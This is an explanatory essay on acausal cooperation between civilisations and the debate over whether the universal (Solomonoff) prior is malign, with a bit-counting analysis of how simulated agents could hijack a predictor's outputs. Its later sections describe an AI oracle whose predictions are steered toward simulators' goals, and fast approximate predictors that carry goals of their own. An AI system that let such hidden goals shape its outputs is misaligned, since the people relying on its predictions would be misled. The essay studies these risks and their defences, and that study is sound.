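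Part of the effect is ordinary statistics. If 60% of a population would answer yes, two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time, but the majority of a random group of 101 will say yes about 98% of the time. This helps only if we know which way the population leans, and we have seen just one civilisation. In an example from Critch, 10% of the population says "good" for a simple reason, 20% says "bad" for a simple reason, and 70% says "good" for a reason too complicated for us to discover. We might confidently answer "bad", even though 80% of the population says "good".

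Readers of the essay objected that distant civilisations may not ask the same questions. One suggested that a civilisation which happily robs outsiders would find "Is stealing bad?" an unnatural question, and would ask separately about stealing from its own members and from others. Critch replied that groups are members of larger systems, so stealing between groups is the same problem on a larger scale. Another reader imagined a civilisation of AI agents that all serve one central intelligence. These agents might constantly take resources from each other without asking, and never think of this as a moral issue.

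Critch answers that the thought experiment stipulates a shared question and a shared wish to agree. This is a fair defence of the claim about what participants in the game would say, but it limits how far the claim applies to parties who never make contact, because nobody sets the question for them. Critch also distinguishes between recognising a norm and following it, so a civilisation could correctly predict that most others would call stealing bad and still steal.

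These questions are still a good place to look for agreement because they have only two answers. Even random choices match half the time, and a simple argument for one answer could raise that rate considerably. But agreeing on an answer leaves much undecided, since two parties who both think trade is good still have to find a price.

### Drawing similar maps

*A sketch of acausal trade in practice* suggests how distant parties could learn enough about each other to trade. An advanced civilisation would develop a science of how civilisations grow, which the essay calls "psychohistory" after the fictional science in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The civilisation would start with its own history, test its theories with simulations, and gradually extend them to species and planets less like its own.

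Such a science couldn't describe each civilisation, so it would sort them into broad groups, for example by whether they care most about happiness, knowledge, fairness or freedom. Suppose only two types were common, one that puts happiness first and one that puts truth first. The first could give its citizens a better understanding of the world without making them much less happy, and the second could make its citizens happier without giving up much truth. If both did so, each would get more of what it wants.

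The essay suggests hedging between compromise rules. There may be only a few bargaining solutions with good theoretical properties. A civilisation could work out what each one recommends and give each recommendation weight in proportion to the number of civilisations likely to prefer that solution, much as a radio sender could divide its power among several frequencies.

This works only if the civilisations have roughly similar beliefs about one another. According to the essay, this is more likely if a few simple principles explain most of how civilisations develop, and some civilisations will probably make themselves easy to predict for this reason. But the civilisations would also have to give similar weights to the different types, and by the essay's own account this may require arbitrary choices when the types live in universes with different physics. Uncertainty about who exists also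 reduces the gains. In one of Treutlein's models with diminishing returns, halving the share of distant parties that each side believes to be of the other type cuts the gains to roughly a quarter.

One reader raised the more basic objection that real agents can't calculate the consequences of their decisions exactly, so they have to approximate, and two agents are very unlikely to use the same approximations unless they are exact copies. But exact copies want the same things and have nothing to trade. Identical approximations may not be necessary, since two people can reach the same conclusion by different routes. The objection does show that the argument needs agents that make decisions similarly but want different things, and nobody has shown how common such pairs are. Treutlein describes a related difficulty, which is that each party is trying to predict what the other would do given its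 own choice, while the other is doing the same.

### Broad choices and exact values

Some of these guesses resemble a choice among a few options, such as whether to cooperate at all or whether trade is good. Guessing the broad groups in the map of civilisations may be similar, since separately trained neural networks also seem to agree better on broad categories than on fine distinctions. But the weights in a compromise rule can take any value on a continuous scale, so two strangers would almost never choose exactly the same ones.

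The two parties may not have to choose the same rule. If Alice follows Nash's rule and Bob follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, she gets 11.13 points and he gets 3.93. Both do better than without cooperation, and the mismatch wastes only about 0.002 of a point. Unlike a radio receiver, which may pick up nothing if it is slightly off the right frequency, a party that is slightly off the right weights still does nearly as much good.

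A disagreement about the kind of rule can be much more serious. If Alice follows Nash's rule while Bob adds up their points, she gets 12.65 and he gets 2.92, which is less than he would have had on his own. The parties have to choose whether to put utilities on a common scale, what to assume would happen without a deal, and whom to count. Each of these is a choice between distinct alternatives, and a mismatch on any of them can shift the weights a lot. The choices are few enough that strangers might match on them, but none has an answer as simple as "stealing is bad".

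Near misses also don't help with joint projects. In one of Oesterheld's examples, 20 people can win a prize only if exactly five of them claim it. If nothing distinguishes the players, their best strategy is for each to claim it with a probability of one-quarter, which wins about 20% of the time. If an organiser gave them numbers, players 1 to 5 could claim it and win every time, but distant civilisations have no organiser. *A sketch of acausal trade in practice* mentions a work of art with parts in many universes as a possible but unimportant form of cooperation, and such a work would face the same problem.

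Help that serves broad goals and requires little sacrifice is therefore the most promising kind. Oesterheld suggests rules of thumb such as giving up a resource only mildly useful to oneself but very valuable to others, and not spending effort on disputes in which equally strong sides would cancel each other out. A party can follow these rules without calculating weights, and loses little if nobody else does the same.

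## Simulated agents that try to guess how we predict

Agents who work out how a distant stranger reasons could use that knowledge to manipulate the stranger instead of cooperating. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that this could happen to anyone who makes predictions with a universal prior, which gives more weight to programs that are shorter on a chosen universal machine. Some of those programs simulate whole worlds, and their inhabitants might want to influence the predictions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains the argument in more detail. "Malign" means that the predictions end up serving someone else's goals.

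### From a short program to an altered prediction

Suppose we attach a camera to an AI system, record what it sees as a string of bits, and use a universal prior to predict the next bits. We discard programs whose output doesn't match the recorded bits, and the rest contribute to the prediction in proportion to their weights.

Many programs can make the same correct predictions. Xu considers four that predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and their surroundings, another the whole Earth, and a third the universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. The bigger simulations take far longer to run, but their programs may be shorter, because the early universe is easier to describe than a planet or a person. A universal prior weights programs only by their length.

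Christiano's concern is with the fourth kind of program. The argument has six steps:

1. A short program can simulate a world with simple laws. If it runs for long enough, intelligent life may evolve there and spread.
2. The inhabitants discover that their laws are simple, and realise that a universal prior would give weight to programs containing them.
3. They study other possible worlds to find out who uses such a prior, and for which decisions.
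4. They work out which features of their own world a program might read off as its output, and arrange those features to spell out correct predictions.
5. Their program keeps its weight while programs that make mistakes drop out.
6. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they change it to get the decision they want.

A program's output rule determines which features of the simulated world it reads off. In Xu's example, the prior includes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could make this program output whatever we liked by moving iron to and from the Moon. The program is too long to have much weight, but we could look for shorter ones.

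Xu argues that a program that gives honest predictions and later false ones need not be longer than one that gives only honest predictions. The program contains the laws and starting state of a world, and the agents who evolve there decide whether to lie, so it needs no instruction to lie.

### The comparison in bits

The manipulators need a program that is short compared with the honest program, which simulates our own world and reads off our camera. Their program has more weight if

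W + R + G < U + C.

W is the length of their world's description, and R is the length of an output rule they can control. G is the number of bits they lose by dividing their efforts. If they divide their influence equally among a trillion predictions, each prediction gets a trillionth of their program's weight, so G is about 40 bits. U is the length of our world's description, and C is the length of the pointer to our camera. Each bit of difference doubles one program's weight relative to the other's.

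Xu thinks W and R could both be tiny. The rules of the Game of Life take about 6 bytes in the most favourable language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for an output rule, such as reading one cell at long intervals. That makes 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu's range runs from 10 to 1,000 bytes. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess. Eight bytes can describe any pattern on an 8 × 8 square, but nobody knows whether such a small pattern could lead to intelligent life.

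C is probably much larger. The honest program has to specify our planet, the camera, the moment the recording starts, and how the physical state of some device translates into 0s and 1s. The manipulators' program doesn't need these details, because the agents can find our camera by reasoning about which worlds contain important predictions. This search counts against their program only through G.

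The agents can also reduce G by choosing which users and decisions to influence. Description lengths depend on the universal machine, so the agents should ignore users whose machines give their world little weight. Xu guesses that between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion users have a favourable machine. Ignoring everyone else makes the share for each remaining user a million to a billion times larger, an advantage of 20 to 30 bits. If only 1 decision in 1,000 is important enough to influence, ignoring the others adds another 10 bits, for a total of 30 to 40.

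### What the agents have to guess

To get this advantage, the agents must guess which universal machine we use, which of our decisions matter, and which output rule applies to their world.

Simulated agents can use their own physics to make guesses about the machine. Christiano imagines a civilisation that finds it could be living inside a Turing machine with only 22 states. Its scientists are unfamiliar with Turing machines, but they have simulated enormous numbers of other civilisations and found that about one in a million uses something equivalent to define a universal prior. This suggests that a civilisation of that kind may be reasoning about them. They can divide their efforts among several machines, so they don't need to be certain. A machine that gets one-thousandth of the effort loses only 10 bits.

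Finding the important decisions could take a great deal of computing power. A single wrong bit eliminates a program, so the agents need to reproduce the camera's record up to the moment of the decision. Xu acknowledges that they might prefer to spend their computing power on other things they value, especially if the record depends on precise details of our history. Inhabitants of a much larger world might find the computation less of a burden.

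The output rule has caused the most disagreement. Agents who guess it are predicting something nobody designed to be predictable, which is usually harder than matching a cooperative partner. But a universal prior works like a receiver that tries every reading of a signal and rejects those that don't fit. The agents therefore don't need to know the correct rule, as long as enough of the total weight falls on rules that read something they control.

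### An output that nobody inside can see

In 2021 the AI researcher Michael Cohen argued that the agents could not make a useful guess. In Cohen's version of the problem, a Turing machine simulates the world on its work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape, which it never reads. Nothing on the output tape affects the simulated world, so the agents cannot find out what the machine is writing by running experiments.

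Suppose the machine has ten states, two work tapes and an input tape, each with two symbols. It can then be in 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 different situations. In each one, it might write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing, which makes

3⁸⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10³⁸

possible output rules. If all of them are equally likely, guessing the right one takes 127 bits. That is almost as much as Xu's estimate for the entire program, which allows only 16 bits for the output rule.

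Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the agents have no relevant evidence. They might find that state 7 controls much of what happens in their world, but they couldn't infer from this what the machine writes in that state. For every rule that writes 1 in some situation, an equally likely rule writes 0 instead. This is relabelling symmetry, as with the unmarked levers, so agents who want the first digit to be 1 can't make that more likely.

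Cohen also doubted that the agents would want to interfere. If they believed that someone was running their world because its output had matched some real data so far, they might expect a wrong prediction to end the simulation. Most inhabitants would then prefer to leave things as they were. Christiano replied that nobody needs to be running their world, since a user might only be reasoning about what the universal prior would predict.

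### Beacons against a camera

Christiano agreed that the agents can't know the output rule, but thought they could still do better than the honest program.

Swapping 0 and 1 hurts the agents very little. Suppose the camera has recorded 0110 and the agents want us to predict a 1 next, so they arrange for their world to spell out 01101. If the rule turns out to swap the digits, the program prints 10010, which disagrees with the record at the first digit, so we rule the program out. The agents lose half of their possible weight, or one bit, but they never accidentally persuade us to predict a 0. The honest program loses half of its possible weight too, because half of the rules that read our camera would swap the digits.

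Similarly, none of Cohen's 3⁸⁰ rules would read a camera. A machine that did would need many more instructions to locate a device in the simulated world and interpret, for example, the magnetism of its hard drive. Both programs therefore need longer output rules, and the important question is which needs fewer extra bits.

Christiano expects the agents to win because they can build beacons that are easy for an output rule to find, whereas nobody designed our camera that way. They could spell out their message in star-sized clumps of matter, in the highest-energy events in their universe, or in the region where the first live cells of a Game of Life pattern appeared. They could also use all of these at once. Every rule that picks up any of the beacons adds to the agents' weight, so a quadrillion equally readable copies would raise that weight as much as making a single rule about 50 bits shorter.

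Christiano supposed, for illustration, that 1 rule in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ reads our camera and 1 in 2⁶⁰⁰ reads the highest-energy events. If the two worlds are equally simple and G is 40 bits, the manipulators' program is then 360 bits shorter than the honest one and has nearly all the weight. These numbers are invented, but with a gap near this large, losing another 20 or 30 bits to a wrong guess would make no practical difference.

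The two sides assume different distributions of output rules. Cohen started with a fixed list of basic rules, all equally likely and chosen independently of what happens in the world, so a beacon is no more likely than any other place to provide the output. Christiano includes longer rules and gives more weight to those that need fewer instructions, so places with short descriptions are more likely to provide the output. This is closer to how a universal prior works. Cohen later accepted that some rules need fewer extra states than others, and that writing a message somewhere in the world makes it slightly more likely to appear in the output.

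But a place that seems conspicuous to the agents may not have a short description on the machine. "The highest-energy event in the universe" is a short phrase for a physicist, but a program that reads only symbols on a tape would first need a definition of energy. The agents can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by building many kinds of beacon. Neither Christiano nor Cohen calculated the lengths for an actual machine, so it is unclear whether a beacon's description would be shorter than a camera's by hundreds of bits, by a few, or at all.

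The agents also arrive late, because the simplest output rules start reading long before life has evolved. Xu points out that very large numbers can have short descriptions, so a rule that waits for 10¹⁰⁰ steps need not be much longer than one that starts immediately. The honest program also has to wait, since our camera didn't exist at the beginning of the universe. A rule could also start when a certain rare pattern appears, which would let the agents choose the moment. Some rules may read the world faster than anyone could change it, so the agents would have to ignore those and concentrate on slower ones.

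### A program that needs no agents

Cohen made a further argument that doesn't depend on the output rule being unknowable. If it helps to concentrate on important predictions, a program could do this directly by searching possible worlds for data that important decisions depend on and printing it. No agents would decide what to do with the data, so there would be no motive to alter a prediction later.

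Cohen gave rough estimates of what each approach would cost:

| What the program has to provide | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A world in which suitable agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| An output that begins only after they are ready | 18 | 10–30 |
| Good guesses about an output they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| A decision to send predictions to important users | 15 | 8–35 |
| A decision to alter a prediction later | 5 | 1–12 |
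| **Total with agents** | **96** | |
| **Direct search without agents** | **30** | **18–100** |

On these figures, the direct program is 66 bits shorter and has about 7 × 10¹⁹ times as much weight, so the manipulators would be irrelevant. Cohen later reduced the estimate for guessing the output from 40 bits to 25, which still left a gap of 51 bits.

Christiano replied that the manipulators could benefit from a direct search too. A program could search many worlds for patterns that look like deliberate messages to users of the prior, instead of starting with one world and waiting for agents to appear. Cohen agreed that this would save a lot of bits. They still disagreed about whether "a message that somebody built to be found" has a shorter description than "data that an important decision depends on". Christiano thought it clearly did, while Cohen first guessed that the two were within 8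 to 15 bits of each other.

Christiano and Cohen also disagreed about how many civilisations would try to influence a prior. The last two decisions in the table together add 20 bits, which Christiano took to mean that only one civilisation in a million would try, and he found this surprisingly low. He argued that a civilisation could use a lottery that gave it a 1% chance of trying, which would cut the resources it used on average by 99% and add only 6.6 bits. Cohen objected that this cuts the benefit as well, much as a 1% chance of buying a $100 pair of shoes costs $1 on average but provides shoes only one time in a hundred.

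But the benefit may fall much less than what they give up to get it. Suppose the manipulators would have 1,000 times the weight of the honest program if they were certain to try, or 99.9% of the total. With a 1% chance of trying, they would still have ten times its weight, or 91% of the total. The lottery is therefore worthwhile if they start with a large lead, but not if the two programs have roughly equal weight.

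### Users that no program can simulate

No program can calculate the exact universal prior. Another critic of Christiano's argument pointed out that anyone who uses it must therefore live in a world that no program can simulate, so the agents can't simulate them. The agents can simulate people who use an approximation, but influencing the exact prior may not influence the approximation.

The difference matters because anyone who wants an answer in a reasonable time has to limit how long programs run. The agents' program is extremely slow because it has to simulate all the empty space and uninhabited galaxies around them, so a practical approximation would leave it out.

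To see how their world affects a user's prediction, the agents would also have to simulate the user simulating their world, and that simulated world would contain the same simulation again. Each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it, so by the time the agents saw which event in their world the user had read off, that event would be in their past.

Defenders of the argument reply that the agents can take shortcuts. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can often guess, without building a copy of the government, what will make it trust a particular adviser. The critic answers that small errors can change the result completely. The layer of slow-moving air around an aeroplane's wing is thin, but an engineer who ignores it will get the forces on the wing badly wrong. A system in which each side's behaviour depends on the other's may be just as sensitive.

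This objection weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. The agents could still affect the exact prior by accident or through good approximate reasoning. But if every real user relies on an approximation, the agents have much less reason to try, and only programs that the approximation includes could endanger those users.

### Adversaria and Predictoria

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth calls the manipulators' world Adversaria and the predictor's world Predictoria. Wyeth quotes computer engineer Wei Dai's version of the argument, which avoids the problem of guessing where a beacon should go. In this version, Adversaria builds a trillion complete physical copies of Predictoria, with hidden machines that can interfere at crucial moments. Picking out a camera in one of the copies takes about as many bits as picking out the original camera in Predictoria.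 If each copy has roughly the same weight as the original, the copies together have a trillion times as much, an advantage of about 40 bits.

Wyeth had previously rejected Christiano's argument on the grounds that a good method of prediction should give simulations exactly the weight they deserve. But a universal prior doesn't assume that it is running on a computer. Under the prior, its observations could come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, so explaining why they come from a robot's camera takes extra bits. The Adversaria theory explains this, because Adversaria is interested only in observers who make decisions. Wyeth compares this to arguing that a conscious person's existence is so unlikely that a conscious creator must have wanted it.

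The theory still requires a lot of Adversaria, according to Wyeth:

- its laws and starting state must be simple;
- intelligent life must evolve there, and probably quite early, since pointing to a very late time may take many bits;
- its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing worlds they will never visit;
- they must have enough computing power for all the simulations;
- they may have to coordinate with other civilisations that are attempting the same thing.

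Predictoria must also meet two conditions. A program, preferably a short one, must be able to simulate it, and its inhabitants must be able to reason about Adversaria well enough for the threat to influence them.

These conditions depend on each other, so we can't simply multiply their probabilities. For example, a civilisation that has filled its universe probably has plenty of computing power. Xu also stresses that the argument needs only one suitable world. But that world must be simple enough to compete with the honest program, so every extra requirement counts against it.

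Wyeth also expects the theory to lose weight over time. Adversaria would interfere after moments that stand out, which have short descriptions. There are at most 2,047 descriptions of ten bits or fewer, so moments this easy to describe must eventually become rare. Each time one passes without interference, Predictoria gains evidence that it isn't in such a simulation. The theory could take many years to lose weight this way, though, and the worry might return whenever there was an important decision to make. Dai argues that the weight doesn't have to fall at all, because Adversaria could stop each altered copy after a while and start a new one that matches everything Predictoria has seen so far.

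Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice, although the argument that it is malign has no obvious logical flaw. That seems a fair summary of the dispute, since most of the important quantities are differences in length between two long descriptions that nobody can write down.

### The same worry without a universal prior

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), Matolcsi argues that the universal prior isn't essential to the argument. Suppose humanity builds a very intelligent machine, the Oracle, that always gives its best prediction. During a crisis with an alien civilisation, we can go to war or give in to the aliens' demands. For each choice, we ask the Oracle whether our president will approve of the decision ten years later. All the ordinary evidence favours war.

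But the Oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation, because a civilisation would need few resources to simulate millions of Oracles facing decisions like this one. It thinks the simulators are probably trying to influence real Oracles. It estimates what most of them would want and concludes that their values are closer to the aliens' than to ours, so they would make the simulated president regret a war. The Oracle therefore honestly predicts that we will be happier if we give in.

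Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is to ask for probabilities without considering how much is at stake in each case. Suppose there are a million simulated Oracles for every real one, but the real decision affects a billion times as much. The Oracle is almost certainly in a simulation, yet the real case matters 1,000 times as much as all the simulated ones combined. We should therefore choose as if the situation were real, even though the Oracle's prediction is mostly about simulations.

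This suggests asking the Oracle to assume it isn't in a simulation, but it is hard to define a simulation precisely enough to exclude every version. Weighing the stakes also requires knowing what we value. An AI system that is still learning its goals by watching people couldn't weigh them safely, because simulators could show it imitation people with different goals.

In a review published with Xu's essay, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy similarly argues that the problem could affect any sufficiently powerful AI system that prefers simple explanations, forms theories directly about its own observations, and can reason well about which civilisations are likely to exist. Kosoy calls the second feature "cartesian", after René Descartes, who treated the mind as separate from the physical world. Such a system has to explain why it sees through one particular camera, and a simple explanation is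 that a simulator cares about that camera.

Another reader doubted that people would behave this way, because we tend to trust vivid experience over long abstract arguments, and most of us wouldn't harm our families because of a theory about distant civilisations. Kosoy replied that people have done terrible things because they believed in heaven and hell, and that a theory of simulators might become much more convincing if it explained details of physics that nothing else could. Until someone has such a theory, an AI system has good reason to distrust its guesses about who might be simulating it.

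### Would an unusual machine protect a predictor?

If manipulators benefit from guessing our universal machine, we might choose one they wouldn't expect. Xu suggests making the choice depend on very precise historical data. Manipulators would then have to simulate our history in great detail to find out which machine we used.

On Xu's figures, this would remove the 20 to 30 bits that manipulators gain by targeting favourable machines. It wouldn't remove the 10 bits they gain by targeting important decisions, or any advantage that a beacon has over a camera. In Christiano's example, a lead of 360 bits would shrink by at most 30 bits, to 330, so the defence would work only if the two programs were already close. Manipulators who had simulated our history well enough to reproduce our camera's record might also have most of the data they needed to identify the machine. And if several groups of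 manipulators cooperated, each could help influence users whose machines favoured another group.

Making the machine stranger doesn't necessarily help. Suppose we use a secret list of a million coin flips to decide which of its first million output digits to reverse. An ordinary program for our world would then print wrong digits unless it included the whole list, which would add about a million bits. The manipulators' program could include the same list and grow by the same amount, and the agents inside it wouldn't need to know. The scrambling makes everyone's predictions worse without changing which program has more weight.

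A machine with a short built-in command for our own world and camera would be much better, since it would shorten the honest program without shortening the manipulators' programs. But to build it, we would need an almost complete description of our physics and of the camera's place in the universe. An arbitrary machine is unlikely to have such a command by luck, and it could just as easily favour one of the manipulators' worlds.

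Another option is to penalise slow programs. Xu describes a rule called the speed prior, which subtracts weight according to the logarithm of a program's running time. If each doubling of the time subtracts one bit, a program that takes 10³⁰ steps loses about 100 bits. This would reduce the weight of programs whose agents have to evolve, learn their physics and study other worlds before they can predict anything. It would also reduce the weight of a program that simply simulates our whole universe, so the program with the most weight might be a fast approximation. The AI researcher Evan Hubinger has argued that such programs could be malign too. Finding the fastest method for a task can take a long time, so a rule that penalises total time may favour a quick search that settles for a slower method, and that method might have goals of its own.

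We could also refuse to use a universal prior for important decisions. Xu points out that if we reason this way, other civilisations may do the same, and then nobody would gain by manipulating the prior. This works only if nearly everyone recognises the danger. A civilisation with enormous computing power might start using a close approximation of the prior as soon as it had the idea, before anyone thought of the objection.

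### Predictors with limited time

Real predictors can't run every program, but they may resemble a universal prior in other ways. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) treats language models as practical approximations to Solomonoff induction, but that doesn't show that they contain simulated civilisations. Simulating a civilisation in enough detail for its inhabitants to study physics would take vastly more computing than any existing model uses to answer a question.

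A simpler approximation considers only programs up to a certain length that finish within a certain time. In a discussion of Wyeth's essay, one reader argued that this is enough to make the method safe, because its total error can't exceed that of any efficient program on its list by more than a fixed number of bits. Another reader replied that manipulators could wait and cause those errors when they mattered most. If the limit were 1,000 bits, for example, it would allow 100 predictions that each gave the true outcome only a 1 in 1,024 chance, since each would add 10 bits of error. Even one such prediction could be disastrous if it persuaded someone to start a war.

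The time limit would exclude programs that simulate entire universes, including the honest program for our own. The remaining programs would have to use approximations, as scientists do, and some might be general methods of prediction. Such a method would be dangerous if it had goals of its own and could tell when its predictions affected them, even if it didn't come from another universe. This danger therefore doesn't depend on most of the difficult guesses in Christiano's argument.

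More data may not correct the problem either, because two approximations of the universal prior can disagree forever. The philosopher Sven Neth also discusses this weakness in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022).

Christiano's original argument therefore doesn't apply directly to current AI systems, and Matolcsi expects that it probably won't matter in the near future. The version that could apply to them only requires a system to start believing it is in a simulation, even if no simulation exists. Such a system would have to guess what the simulators want, and if it had no idea, it would have no reason to change its predictions in any particular direction. But Kosoy warns against relying on a system's inability to make these guesses, because a more capable one might succeed. Kosoy thinks a reliable defence would probably have to change how the system's theories relate to its observations,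 so that it treats itself as part of the world it predicts.
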